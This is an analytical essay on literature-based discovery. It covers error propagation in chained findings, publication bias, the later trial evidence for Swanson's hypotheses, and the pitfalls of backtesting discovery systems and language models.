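A and C may be related even if a published link between them is false. If a chain with no false links always gives a true hypothesis, and a share b of all pairs are related, the hypothesis is true with probability 0.24 + 0.76b. When only one pair in 1,000 is related, the 0.76b term adds almost nothing. It adds more in a biological system where nearly all the parts affect one another, but a random guess would often be right there too.

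Hypotheses from combined findings can still speed up research, though, if they are true more often than the ideas scientists would otherwise test, many of which come from the same unreliable papers. If 10% of the scientists' own ideas succeed, hypotheses from two-link chains will do better as long as a sound chain leads to a true hypothesis more than about 42% of the time. Neither rate is known for most fields, so a 24% chance that a chain is sound is not enough to tell whether its hypotheses are better than the alternatives.

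The argument from several paths is more fragile because it depends on the paths failing independently. Suppose three findings about A all come from one laboratory, whose supply of A may be contaminated, so that the findings are either all true or all false. The chance that at least one path holds is then 0.49 × (1 − 0.51³), or 42.5% instead of 56%. However many Bs the laboratory adds, the chance cannot exceed 49%. If the three findings about C also share a source and are all true or all false, the chance falls to 24%, the same as for a single path.

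Some paths provide no evidence. *Seeking Informativeness in Literature Based Discovery* (Preiss, 2014) ran an LBD program on the papers that Swanson could have used for his fish oil hypothesis. Without filtering, the program found two terms connecting fish oil with Raynaud's disease, "patient" and "volunteer helper".

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, looked for shared errors in real papers. They compared 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity with the results of LINCS L1000, a very large automated experiment that measured such effects in human cells. Two papers on the same claim agreed on the direction of the effect 98.9% of the time when they had an author in common, and 88.9% of the time when they came from separate teams.

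Claims replicated less often when a few central authors had produced much of the support, even though there was more agreement about them. A claim supported by many papers, all from such a community, had about the same predicted chance of replication as a claim from a single paper. Belikov and colleagues similarly found that claims about genes were more likely to be correct when more communities supported them, and less likely when the supporting papers shared authors, institutions and citations. Both studies used cells in a dish as the standard of truth, so some claims that failed may be true in the body. A synthesis system should count independent groups rather than papers, which is fairly easy because author lists and citations are public.

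### More candidates than anyone can test

Any two concepts form a possible hypothesis, so n concepts make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Preiss gives the sizes of two vocabularies that literature-based discovery (LBD) programs use. Medical Subject Headings, the codes that indexers assign to medical papers, has 22,500 entries, which make about 253 million pairs. The Unified Medical Language System, a larger medical vocabulary, has 561,155 concepts, which make about 157 billion pairs.

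Doubling the number of concepts roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so testing them all in the same time would take about four times as many laboratories. If the world's laboratories tested 100,000 pairs a year, they would need about 2,500 years to test every pair in the smaller vocabulary alone.

The share of pairs worth testing probably falls as the vocabulary grows. If every concept has 20 important partners regardless of the vocabulary's size, about one pair in 1,100 is real in the smaller vocabulary and about one in 28,000 in the larger. In Ioannidis's formula, this means a very low R. His example is a study that scans 100,000 gene variants, ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, a significant result makes a variant 12 times as likely to affect risk, but the probability is still only about 0.12%. Bias of 0.10 reduces it to 0.044%.

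So programs have to discard most candidates before anyone runs an experiment. When Preiss started from somatomedin C, a hormone involved in growth, the unfiltered program returned 82,601 concepts, about 15% of the larger vocabulary. Combining filters cut this to 3,005, still far more than a laboratory could test. Filters can also remove good candidates. One filter that removed the most common linking terms also removed oestrogen, so the program could no longer find a published hypothesis connecting oestrogen with Alzheimer's disease.

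### Better ranking or more candidates

Laboratories can test so few candidates that they need the best ones at the top of the list. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) modelled this problem for drug discovery. In the model, every candidate has a score on a cheap test, such as an experiment on cells, and a true value, such as its benefit to patients. The test's predictive validity is the correlation between the two across all candidates. A company takes forward only the highest-scoring candidates, and it can require a higher score if it screens more candidates.

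The table uses the model to show what share of selected candidates succeed if 1% of all candidates would succeed.

| Predictive validity | Company selects the best 1 in 1,000 | Company selects the best 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |

At a predictive validity of 0.4, screening ten times as many candidates raises the success rate from 14% to 21%. Raising predictive validity to 0.5 without extra screening increases the success rate slightly more. At a predictive validity of 0.1, the extra screening is almost useless because the highest scores are mostly noise. Scannell and Bosley found that a 0.1 gain in predictive validity outweighed a tenfold increase in screening over much of the range they examined. They suspect that many people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as too small to matter.

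Several weak tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In another of their examples, a company with a single test of validity 0.9 had to screen 14 candidates for each true success it found. With three tests in a row, each of validity 0.6, it had to screen 70, and a larger share of its selections were wrong. A second test can make the selection less accurate if it agrees closely with the first but poorly with the true outcome. This could easily happen if one language model checks another's hypotheses and both learned from the same papers.

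Scannell and Bosley tried to explain why the cost of developing a new drug rose almost 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists became much faster at making and screening molecules. They suggest that researchers found drugs for the diseases that had good laboratory models, and were left with diseases whose models predict poorly. This hypothesis is hard to test because most candidate drugs never reach patients, so nobody can measure precisely how well the models predict.

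Literature synthesis could still be useful under their model. It makes candidates easy to generate, which helps little by itself, but it might also improve predictive validity by bringing together evidence that no single scientist has read. Errors in the record reduce that improvement.

### How a false claim becomes an accepted fact

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) shows how publication bias can mislead even a system that builds only on claims that many papers support. In the paper's model, researchers test one claim repeatedly, and journals publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones. Readers revise their belief after each paper as though journals published everything, until they are almost certain that the claim is true or that it is false.

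Suppose studies with 60% power and a significance threshold of 0.05 test a false claim 1,000 times, and journals publish all the positive results but only 10% of the negative ones. By chance, 50 tests come out positive and 950 negative, so journals publish 50 positive papers and 95 negative ones. Readers multiply the odds that the claim is true by 12 for each positive paper (0.60/0.05) and by 0.42 for each negative one (0.40/0.95), so one positive paper cancels almost three negative ones. Because journals contain fewer than two negative papers for each positive one, each new paper on average makes readers more confident in the false claim.

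Nissen and colleagues found that, with these error rates and a strict standard of proof, false claims usually became accepted as facts unless negative results were at least 20% as likely as positive ones to be published. The real figure was lower in a study they cite of antidepressant trials, where 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive but only 3 of 24 negative trials were published as negative. Another 5 negative trials were published with their results recast as positive.

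Requiring more evidence does not help when publication bias is this strong, because the additional papers push belief in the same direction. Selective analysis makes the problem worse by producing more false positives. If 25% of studies of false claims come out positive while readers assume only 5% do, readers will accept some false claims even when journals publish every negative result.

A reader who knew how many negative results were missing could correct for them. In the example, that reader would multiply the odds by only 2.7 for a positive paper and by less than 0.1 for a negative one. An AI system could do this calculation for every claim it reads, but it would need to know the publication rate, which Nissen and colleagues say researchers usually cannot estimate accurately.

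Real science has some protection against false claims that the basic model leaves out. A negative result becomes more interesting once most people believe a claim. In a version of the model where journals published such results more readily, false claims became accepted much less often. Researchers also lose interest in some claims before settling them, and a false claim may eventually conflict with other facts. Nissen and colleagues apply their model only to modest facts that rest on one or two dozen studies, not to conclusions with massive support, such as the link between smoking and cancer.

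The drug and gene claims give a partial check on the model. Danchev and colleagues found that claims with very strong support, from about seven papers on average, matched the automated experiment 45.5% more often than chance. Claims with little support, usually from a single paper, matched it 19% more often than chance. So agreement among papers is useful evidence, at least when the teams are independent. But a synthesis system could not use agreement to assess 89% of the claims, because they had only one supporting paper.

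## Case histories: Swanson's hypotheses and their later trials

Arithmetic can show how errors multiply along a chain of findings, but finding out how often hypotheses from such chains are right requires testing them. Swanson's hypotheses are the best known, and he published the earliest in 1986, so doctors have had plenty of time to try them on patients. People who argue that literature-based discovery (LBD) works usually cite these cases. For example, *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* lists three hypotheses, on fish oil for Raynaud's disease, magnesium for migraine, and a heart-rhythm disorder in endurance athletes, and says that clinical trials later validated them all. The evidence from the trials and reviews is much less clear.

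### Fish oil for Raynaud's disease

Raynaud's disease makes the small arteries of the fingers clamp shut in the cold. Doctors call it primary when it occurs alone and secondary when it accompanies another illness, such as the connective-tissue disease scleroderma.

Swanson built his argument from two groups of articles. The 25 articles in the first group together showed that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous, makes platelets (the cells that start a clot) less likely to clump, and alters how blood vessels react. The 34 in the second dealt with how such changes might relieve Raynaud's disease. He found no article that connected the two groups. In the ABC model, these changes are several Bs between fish oil and the disease, but they were hardly independent, since all the evidence for them came from research on fish oil and the circulation.

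*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989) reported a trial of the idea. The researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. Neither the patients nor the assessors knew which oil each patient was taking. The fish oil supplied 6.6 grams of omega-3 fatty acids a day. After 12 weeks, all the patients took olive oil for another five weeks. At each visit, the researchers measured blood flow in a finger at a series of temperatures down to 10°C and timed how long the flow took to stop.

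In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes at 6 weeks (p = 0.04). This compares patients with their own earlier results, so a change of season, for example, could also explain the rise. The comparison with olive oil is more useful. Among patients with the primary form who had reacted to the cold at the start, 5 of 11 on fish oil no longer did at 6 or 12 weeks, against 1 of 9 on olive oil. Finger blood pressure at 10°C was also 32 mm Hg higher with fish oil (p = 0.02).

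The trial report gives p = 0.05 for the difference between 5 of 11 and 1 of 9. Fisher's exact test, the usual choice for groups this small, gives about 0.16, while a one-sided test meant for larger samples gives 0.05. DiGiacomo and colleagues concluded that fish oil helps in primary but not secondary Raynaud's. However, at most 12 of the 32 patients had the secondary form, too few to rule out a benefit.

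After the researchers presented the result at a conference, Swanson (1989) argued in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* that it supported his main point about separate literatures as sources of new knowledge. One small trial is weak support even for the fish oil hypothesis. If one in ten hypotheses of this kind is true, then by Ioannidis's formula a positive trial with 60% power raises the probability that the hypothesis is true to 57%, or to 33% if bias turns a tenth of negative results into positive ones.

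By 2009, 23 years after Swanson's paper, further trials had neither established the benefit of fish oil for Raynaud's nor ruled it out. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) reviewed 20 randomised trials of nine kinds of treatment, from acupuncture to therapeutic gloves. Three tested essential fatty acids, the family that includes those in fish oil. The meta-analysis found no significant differences for any of the nutritional supplements. Most of the 20 trials were negative, of poor quality and from before 1990, and the reviewers called the literature inconclusive on nearly everything.

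### Magnesium for migraine, and arginine

Swanson's 1988 hypothesis that magnesium supplements might help against migraine has done better. He noticed that magnesium affects bodily processes that make people prone to attacks. In one such process, according to the 2020 review *Headaches and Magnesium*, serotonin released during an attack narrows blood vessels in the brain, and magnesium can block the narrowing.

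The same review describes an early placebo-controlled trial in 20 women with menstrual migraine. Those who took 360 mg of magnesium a day from ovulation until their period for two cycles had fewer headaches and less pain. Several other trials of oral magnesium followed. *Magnesium and Migraine*, a review from February 2025, found eight randomised trials of prevention, seven with some favourable results. *The Role of Magnesium in Depression, Migraine, Alzheimer's Disease, and Cognitive Health*, also from 2025, reports that daily doses of 400 to 600 mg made attacks rarer and milder in several trials, especially in menstrual migraine and migraine with aura (warning symptoms such as flickering lights).

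Seven out of eight is more than chance alone would produce if magnesium did nothing, but "some favourable results" is an easy standard to meet. A trial that records the number, length and severity of attacks and the use of painkillers has four chances to show a benefit, and trials that showed none may not have been published. The trials also used different magnesium salts, and counting favourable trials doesn't measure the size of the benefit. It is reasonable to believe that magnesium prevents some attacks in some patients, but it is unclear how many.

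Doctors have also given magnesium by drip to stop an attack already under way, with less consistent results. *Magnesium for Pain Treatment in 2021* covers nine such trials with 622 patients. Magnesium reduced pain in four of them but not in the other five. Swanson had proposed a supplement, so the trials of oral magnesium are the fairer test of his idea.

Swanson's 1990 paper, *Somatomedin C and Arginine*, is harder to score. It concerns arginine, an amino acid, and somatomedin C, a messenger for growth hormone now usually called IGF-1. Swanson said that reading the two literatures together could reveal an important but neglected area of research, which might eventually improve the understanding of wasting diseases and of degeneration in old age. Whether this counts as a success depends on the outcome chosen. For instance, arginine might raise the level of somatomedin C in the blood without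 adding any muscle to a wasting patient. The essay that lists the three validated hypotheses cites the 1990 paper only as a further publication and gives no outcome for it, and omissions like this can easily produce a list of successes without anyone hiding a failure.

### Atrial fibrillation in endurance athletes

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that starts in the heart's upper chambers, the atria. Swanson read in other people's papers that endurance athletes had a raised risk of it, though in the popular account he predicted this in 2006 and later studies proved him right. Swanson (2006), in *Atrial fibrillation in athletes*, describes how a computer-assisted search of more than 16,000 articles led him to a few that reported surprisingly many cases among healthy middle-aged runners and other athletes. Such reports were several years old by then. *Long-Term Sports Practice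 and Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2023 review, describes a 1998 comparison by Karjalainen and colleagues in which 5.3% of endurance athletes had the disorder without other heart disease, against 0.9% of men in the general population.

Swanson's own hypothesis was that inflammation might help cause fibrillation in endurance athletes. He listed the terms shared by the literatures on fibrillation and endurance exercise, and several concerned inflammation. Some papers reported that overtraining can cause chronic inflammation. Others linked fibrillation with high levels of C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises in the blood during inflammation. He therefore predicted that older athletes who had trained hard for over a decade and had fibrillation would have higher CRP than similar athletes without it. If that proved right, he thought a trial of anti-inflammatory treatment would be worthwhile.

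Researchers have since confirmed the raised risk many times. *Atrial fibrillation risk in athletes* (Myrstad, Mølmshaug and Johansen, 2026) puts it at about double for middle-aged and older male athletes, and almost seven times for 121 former elite rowers. The role of inflammation is still open. *Atrial Fibrillation in Athletes* (Alameh, Al Fout and colleagues, 2026) includes it among several mechanisms, alongside stretched and scarred atria and changes in the nerve signals that control the heart. *Clinical and Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance Characteristics of Veteran Male Endurance Athletes* (Javed, Botis and colleagues, 2025) still described how the disorder develops in older male athletes as unclear.

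A study by Dorian, Gustafson and colleagues (2024), *Exercise-Dependent Modulation of Immunological Response Pathways in Endurance Athletes*, comes close to the comparison Swanson proposed. The researchers measured blood proteins around a bout of endurance exercise in athletes with and without fibrillation, and CRP was among the proteins that differed between the groups. This fits his prediction but doesn't settle it, because he expected a lasting difference and the study examined the response to exercise.

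Even a lasting difference would not show that CRP causes the disorder. *The Role of Biochemical Cardiac Markers in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2023 review, mentions a genetic test of that idea. Some people inherit gene variants that raise their CRP for life, and they should have more fibrillation if CRP causes it. The analysis did not support a causal role. CRP could still be a sign of another inflammatory process that causes the disorder. *Transcriptomic Bioinformatic Analyses of Atria Uncover Involvement of Pathways Related to Strain* describes an experiment in which intense exercise made mice vulnerable to fibrillation only if an inflammatory signal called TNF was working. TNF seemed to permit the accompanying changes in gene activity, though, rather than cause them.

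Swanson's hypothesis was therefore sensible and partly supported. The finding that people count as his success is well established, but it was already in the papers he read.

### Whether the links were new

A hypothesis that somebody has already published adds nothing to the number of findings per year, even if it is true. Ronald Kostoff, an analyst at the US Office of Naval Research, checked the best-known LBD papers for this problem. Kostoff, Block and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Literature-Related Discovery* that most, if not all, of the methods they examined had produced no real candidates for discovery.

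Kostoff and colleagues questioned the novelty of even Swanson's fish oil hypothesis. By the early 1980s many researchers were studying how fish oil affects clotting and circulation, and Kostoff's group found it hard to believe that none of them had thought of Raynaud's disease. In 1984 Woodcock and colleagues published "Beneficial effect of fish oil on blood viscosity in peripheral vascular disease". Hospitals commonly list Raynaud's under peripheral vascular disease, so Kostoff's group rated Swanson's step as "incremental" at best. They blamed poor indexing and narrow searches for the apparent gap in the literature.

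This argument is only partly convincing. Peripheral vascular disease usually means arteries narrowed by fatty deposits, whereas in Raynaud's the arteries go into spasm. A treatment for one may not help the other, and a doctor who had read Woodcock's paper would still have had to make the connection to Raynaud's. But the literatures Swanson connected were certainly less separate than "two literatures that ignore each other" suggests.

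The objection is stronger against some later systems. In 2004 Srinivasan and colleagues used a program to propose curcumin, a compound in turmeric, as a new treatment for multiple sclerosis, inflammatory bowel disease and disorders of the eye. Kostoff and colleagues found earlier papers or patents for all of these uses. Natarajan and Bright had linked curcumin to the treatment of multiple sclerosis in June 2002, and Sugimoto and colleagues had suggested it for inflammatory bowel disease the same year. The program missed this work because it searched only the subject headings that indexers attach to papers, which often leave out details mentioned in the abstract. A modern system that searches full text should miss earlier work less often.

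Kostoff raised the same complaint about three proposals from the program LitLinker. Its developers, Pratt and Yildiz, replied that counting patents was too harsh because their program had searched only medical papers. The dispute is partly about words. A doctor who has never seen the patent may benefit from the suggestion, but the program has found an existing idea rather than combined findings into a new one.

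Two literatures may also be separate for a good reason. Another group's program suggested insulin for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, because patients often have trouble regulating blood sugar. Huntington's researchers already knew about this problem. A specialist whom Kostoff and colleagues consulted advised against insulin unless the patient also had diabetes that required it. Researchers seldom publish papers about ideas they considered and dropped, so a program usually cannot distinguish a rejected idea from an overlooked one.

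Kostoff and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they were not neutral judges. They read about 270,000 phrases by eye and listed roughly 130 "potential discoveries" for Raynaud's disease, including agar-agar, guar gum and reflexotherapy. The list also includes fish oil, even though the same report disputes its novelty. They offered these as hypotheses that still needed laboratory or clinical tests, so the list shows how many candidates a search can produce, but not how many are right.

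They advised looking at rare phrases, because somebody has probably already thought of a link that dozens of teams have studied. This favors new ideas but makes errors more likely, since claims supported by a single paper did much worse than widely supported ones in the comparison by Danchev and colleagues. Searchers who want unfamiliar links will therefore tend to find poorly supported ones, and if they insist on strong support, they will tend to rediscover what specialists already know. Swanson's best cases avoided this problem because each half of the argument was well known to a different group of people. Nobody has shown how common such cases are.

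### A test in mice

Wren and colleagues were among the very few LBD groups to test a hypothesis in the laboratory themselves, in 2004. Their program counted the related terms that two subjects shared and compared that count with the number expected in a random network of terms. Chlorpromazine, an old antipsychotic drug, ranked highly among the subjects it linked to cardiac hypertrophy, a harmful thickening of the heart muscle. The researchers gave the drug to mice, and it reduced the thickening.

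The chlorpromazine hypothesis counts as a hit, but Kostoff and colleagues doubted that it would ever help a patient. The drug can disturb the heart's rhythm, and doctors have reported sudden deaths among people taking it. Two specialists in cardiac hypertrophy saw no good reason to try it in humans. A 2002 patent had also claimed a group of related drugs for the same condition, although journals seem to have published nothing on that use.

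Kostoff and colleagues also suspected that the drug ranked highly *because* it harms the heart. Papers on its side effects mention the drug and the heart together, and a program that only counts shared terms can't tell harm from benefit. If they were right, the mouse result was partly luck. A language model that reads the sentences can tell the two apart, so this weakness is mainly a problem with the older programs. With either method, a result in mice may still not hold in patients.

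### What a few successes say about a hit rate

Swanson picked topics he had a personal connection to. He had Raynaud's disease, migraines and chronic atrial fibrillation, and he was a keen runner. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* treats this as a serious objection. Citing a 2009 paper by Kostoff and colleagues, it argues that Swanson's method is better described as a way to find support for a personal hunch.

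Swanson's choice of topics doesn't make his hypotheses any less likely to be true. A patient who has read about his own illness for years may be unusually good at spotting which of a hundred linking terms matters. If so, the hit rate reflects Swanson's judgment as well as his software, and we can't expect a program that runs through thousands of diseases without him to match it. Nobody knows how many other pairs of topics he looked at and abandoned.

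Other researchers' cases add little to the sample. In 2012 Neil Smalheiser, Swanson's long-time collaborator, counted only about twenty papers that proposed hypotheses from LBD systems, a small number for a field then 26 years old, and few of those hypotheses had been tested. However, scientists may use such a tool without mentioning it. A biologist who gets an idea from Arrowsmith and then spends two years on experiments will write about the experiments, just as few papers credit the search engine that found a useful reference.

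This reply is plausible, and the true number of successes could be larger than the published one. But the hit rate is not necessarily higher, because a biologist whose experiments failed would be even less likely to mention the tool, or to publish at all. Nobody knows whether the missing successes outnumber the missing failures.

Suppose LBD groups proposed 20 hypotheses, and other scientists tested five and confirmed four. The hit rate would be 80% among those tested, but anywhere from 20% to 95% among all 20, depending on how many of the 15 untested hypotheses were correct. Since scientists prefer to test ideas that look promising, the overall rate would probably be below 80%. Swanson's four hypotheses are too few to give a more precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample and two had succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would run from 7% to 93%.

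The cases do support the more modest claim that a careful reader of separate literatures can sometimes find an idea worth testing in a trial. Magnesium is the best example. To estimate how often such ideas succeed, researchers would need to fix a list of proposals in advance and test all of them or a random sample. If they randomly chose 30 of Kostoff's 130 candidates and six worked, the 95% confidence interval would be about 8% to 39%. They would also need to test a similar number of ideas that Raynaud's specialists came up with on their own, because a 20% success rate would speed up research only if the specialists' rate were lower.

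## Backtests: predicting later findings from earlier papers

Testing a random sample of hypotheses drawn from the literature on patients would take years and a lot of money. A backtest is a cheap substitute. Researchers give a system only papers from before some past date, have it predict later findings, and score the predictions against what scientists went on to report.

### How a backtest works

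The researchers fix a cutoff date, say 1 January 2004, and withhold every later paper. They then list the candidates, for example all the drugs that no paper before the cutoff mentions together with migraine. The system ranks the candidates, and the researchers check which ones later papers connected with migraine. If later papers connected 10 of the top 50 drugs with migraine, the system's precision is 20%. That number means little without a baseline. If 2% of all the candidates were later connected with migraine, 50 random picks would have included about one such drug instead of ten.

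LBD researchers long relied on an easier test. They ran their programs on papers from before Swanson's publications and reported success if fish oil came up for Raynaud's disease, or magnesium for migraine. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt (2008), in *Evaluation of Literature-Based Discovery Systems*, explain why this is weak evidence. A program may return hundreds or thousands of terms for a disease, and finding one good term among them doesn't show that the others are any good. The developers know the answer in advance, so they can adjust the program until it finds that answer, and it may then do badly on other diseases. The test also rates two programs equally if both find magnesium, even if one returns far more irrelevant terms. The fish oil hypothesis is also still unproven, so a program that rediscovers it has matched Swanson's reasoning but may not have found anything true about Raynaud's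 disease.

Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt backtested their program, LitLinker. They ran it for ten randomly chosen diseases on papers from before 2004, then checked the papers of the next 31 months. A term that LitLinker linked to a disease counted as correct if the two first appeared together in one of these later papers. They call the resulting precision a lower bound, because a link that nobody had published by 2006 might still appear in 2010. But this scoring also overstates precision, because a drug counts as a correct prediction for migraine even if the later paper is a trial that found it useless against migraine.

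### Thermoelectric materials

The best-known backtest comes from materials science. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) used the word embeddings described earlier, which were based on 3.3 million abstracts. They trained a separate set of embeddings for each of 18 cutoff years from 2001 to 2018, using only abstracts up to the cutoff. From each set they took the 50 materials closest to "thermoelectric" that no abstract had yet mentioned alongside a thermoelectric keyword. On average, these materials were eight times as likely to appear with such a keyword within five years as a random material not yet studied as a thermoelectric.

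Random materials are a weak baseline, though. Most good thermoelectrics have a band gap, a range of energies that electrons in the material cannot have. The top 50 were only three times as likely to appear as random materials with a band gap. Someone who knew only that textbook fact could therefore have done about 2.7 times as well as chance without reading any abstracts. There is no comparison with candidates that a thermoelectrics specialist would have picked, which is the comparison that matters for speed-up.

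One of the top five candidates from the 2009 cutoff, a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, was first reported as a thermoelectric in 2012 and is now among the best thermoelectrics known. Papers suggested two others as good thermoelectrics about eight or nine years after the cutoff. Nobody had studied the remaining two, which contain expensive or toxic elements.

Tshitoyan and colleagues also compared their ranking with materials' power factors, one component of how well a material turns heat into electricity. The ten highest-ranked candidates with calculated power factors averaged 2.4 times the average for known thermoelectrics. Across 83 materials with laboratory measurements, the ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the measured power factors, compared with only 0.31 for the calculated values. But these materials had already been measured, and some abstracts may have praised the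 better ones. The correlation therefore shows that the word lists contained existing knowledge, which is easier to achieve than forecasting.

### Predicting where scientists will look

A system can do well in a backtest by predicting scientists' behaviour. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, built a network that connects materials and properties with the researchers who write about them. Their model uses almost none of the papers' text. It simulates random walks that start at a property, move to a paper that mentions it, then to an author or material in that paper, then to another paper by that author or about that material, and so on. Materials that often appear near the property in these walks become the candidates.

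On the materials backtest, with a 2001 cutoff, this method was on average about twice as precise as Tshitoyan's. It was 43% more precise at predicting new uses for approved drugs. The gap was largest for COVID-19. With a cutoff at the start of 2020, 38% of the candidates from one version of the model had entered clinical trials by the end of the year, compared with 10% for a model that used only text.

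Knowing who works with whom was thus more useful for prediction than knowing what their papers contained. Sourati and Evans explain that scientists try what they have already come across through their own work or their colleagues'. Such a forecast could help a company that wants to know what its rivals will test next. It is less useful to a patient, because entering a trial doesn't prove that a drug works. Any system that listed hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 would count as correct by this standard, because dozens of trials tested it, even though the large ones found no benefit.

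Sourati and Evans then used their model to look for "alien" hypotheses that scientists would be unlikely to think of. They ranked candidates by how similar their word lists were to the property's, but gave extra credit to those far from the property in the network of researchers. As they increased this credit, fewer candidates appeared in later papers, and those that did took longer to appear. The candidates' scores on theoretical measures, such as the calculated power factor, held up much better, and at moderate settings they exceeded the average for published discoveries. Some of the candidates that looked best in theory would therefore have scored poorly in a backtest. But theory is also an uncertain guide, since the correlation between calculated and measured power factors was 0.31, and nobody had made most of these candidates in a laboratory.

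### When the answer key is wrong

Predicting what scientists will publish differs from predicting what is true. For example, a backtest might score predictions of whether each of 100 drugs raises or lowers a gene's activity, using later papers as the answer key. If 20 of those answers are wrong, a system that was right about every drug would score 80%, while one that predicted every published answer, including the errors, would score 100%.

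Many errors in the answer key do more harm than random ones would, because they have regular causes and a system can predict them. Journals prefer positive results, and researchers tend to find what their colleagues expect. A system can learn both biases from earlier papers. It may then correctly predict that a paper will report a benefit from a drug, even if the drug does nothing.

Recent backtests of language models also mostly take their answers from the literature. In *BIODISCO*, Ke, George and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which several copies of a language model search papers and a medical database, propose a hypothesis and criticise it. They tested it on 300 pairs, such as a chemical and a gene, whose relation other researchers had taken from more recent papers. The hypotheses gave the right direction of the relation (such as raises or lowers) for 90% of the chemical–gene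 pairs, 82% of the disease–gene pairs and 83% of the gene–gene pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

These high scores come from a test that leaves out much of the difficulty. Ke and colleagues excluded pairs with no known relation, so the system never had to judge whether a relation existed, and most possible pairs have none. The published direction may also be wrong. New claims usually rest on a single paper at first, and single-paper claims did poorly in the comparison by Danchev and colleagues.

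Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BioVerge*, tried to make the answers more reliable by taking them only from the 50 highest-ranked journals. Their benchmark has a cutoff of 1 January 2024, and its answers are 177 relations involving diabetes that appeared during that year. Journal rank is a doubtful safeguard, since the cancer biology replication project also chose prominent papers and failed to confirm most of the positive results it tested.

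Another benchmark, *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models can combine two papers into a new idea, much as Swanson did. Models read summaries of two papers and predict the main idea of a later paper that built on both. An AI judge then scores how similar the prediction is to the real idea, from 1 to 10. A small open model averaged 4.75, which on the judge's scale means roughly the right topic without the core contribution. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did about the same. After the researchers trained the small model by rewarding similarity to later papers, it scored 34% higher than Gemini 3 Pro. The training gave the same reward whether the later paper was right or wrong, so nobody knows whether the model's ideas also became more likely to be true.

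A model can also score well by making vague predictions. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models read a research community's papers up to a cutoff date and name up to five ideas the community would pursue. Across 624 exercises, two small Qwen2.5 models scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A separate assessment, made without knowledge of the outcomes, found that the Qwen2.5 models gave broader forecasts. A forecast of "better ways to handle long documents" is more likely to come true than one that names a specific method, but it gives a researcher less information. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of the Qwen2.5 models' advantage came from breadth.

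### Leakage

Backtests of language models may also suffer from leakage, which means that the training data already contains the later findings that the test is meant to withhold. Older LBD programs used only the papers that researchers gave them, so a cutoff date was easy to enforce. Developers train language models on vast collections of text that they seldom disclose in full. That text may include a result even if the paper was published after the text was collected, because scientists post preprints and give talks.

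Tshitoyan and colleagues avoided the problem by retraining their word lists for every cutoff year. Retraining a leading language model that often would be far too expensive, so researchers have to test it on results published after its training data ended. For a new model, this leaves only a few months of papers, too short a time for most hypotheses to reach a trial. Old models allow a longer test but are out of date. To predict hypotheses published in August 2023, Ke and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended in September 2021, and blocked its search tool from returning papers published after December 2022. Its hypotheses resembled the published ones about twice as closely as published hypotheses on different topics resembled one another, which is a weak baseline.

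Some researchers look for leakage in the forecasts themselves. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) used a second AI model to check each forecast for the names of systems, papers or data sets that did not exist before the cutoff. The checker passed any forecast that contained no names. This catches a model that cites the paper it is supposed to be predicting, but misses one that remembers the result and leaves out the name.

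The question can leak information too. In the test by He-Yueya and colleagues, an AI model that had read the later paper chose the two earlier ones. A scientist in 2023 would have had to find the right pair among millions of papers, without being told that the pair was worth combining.

### Predicting experimental results

Some tests involve predicting the outcome of a particular experiment. Since somebody has already decided to run the experiment, success doesn't depend on predicting which topics will attract scientists' attention.

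The most cited backtest is BrainBench, from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). It uses abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each of 200 test items, a neuroscientist wrote a second version of the abstract with a different result, for instance by changing "decreases" to "increases", and left the background and methods alone. Participants had to pick the real abstract. The researchers took a language model's choice to be the version to which it assigned the higher probability. The models averaged 81.4% and 171 human experts 63.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Restricting the human answers to those with the most self-reported expertise raised the human score only to 66.2%. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports 86% for a model with extra training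 on neuroscience papers.

Leakage probably does not explain the result. Luo and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test items, and it still beat the experts. A more serious problem is that scientists write an abstract after they know the result, so its opening can hint at what they found. An abstract that opens with the harm an excess of some protein can cause will probably go on to report an excess. The models' scores fell sharply when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were using the rest of the abstract, but they may have used such hints as well as the methods. A scientist planning an experiment has no finished abstract to give the model.

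*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench, which suggests that the skill comes from general pattern learning and not from following an argument as a person would. Such patterns can still be useful for choosing experiments. But BrainBench treats the published result as the correct answer, and nobody repeated the 200 experiments, so some of the patterns could come from publication bias.

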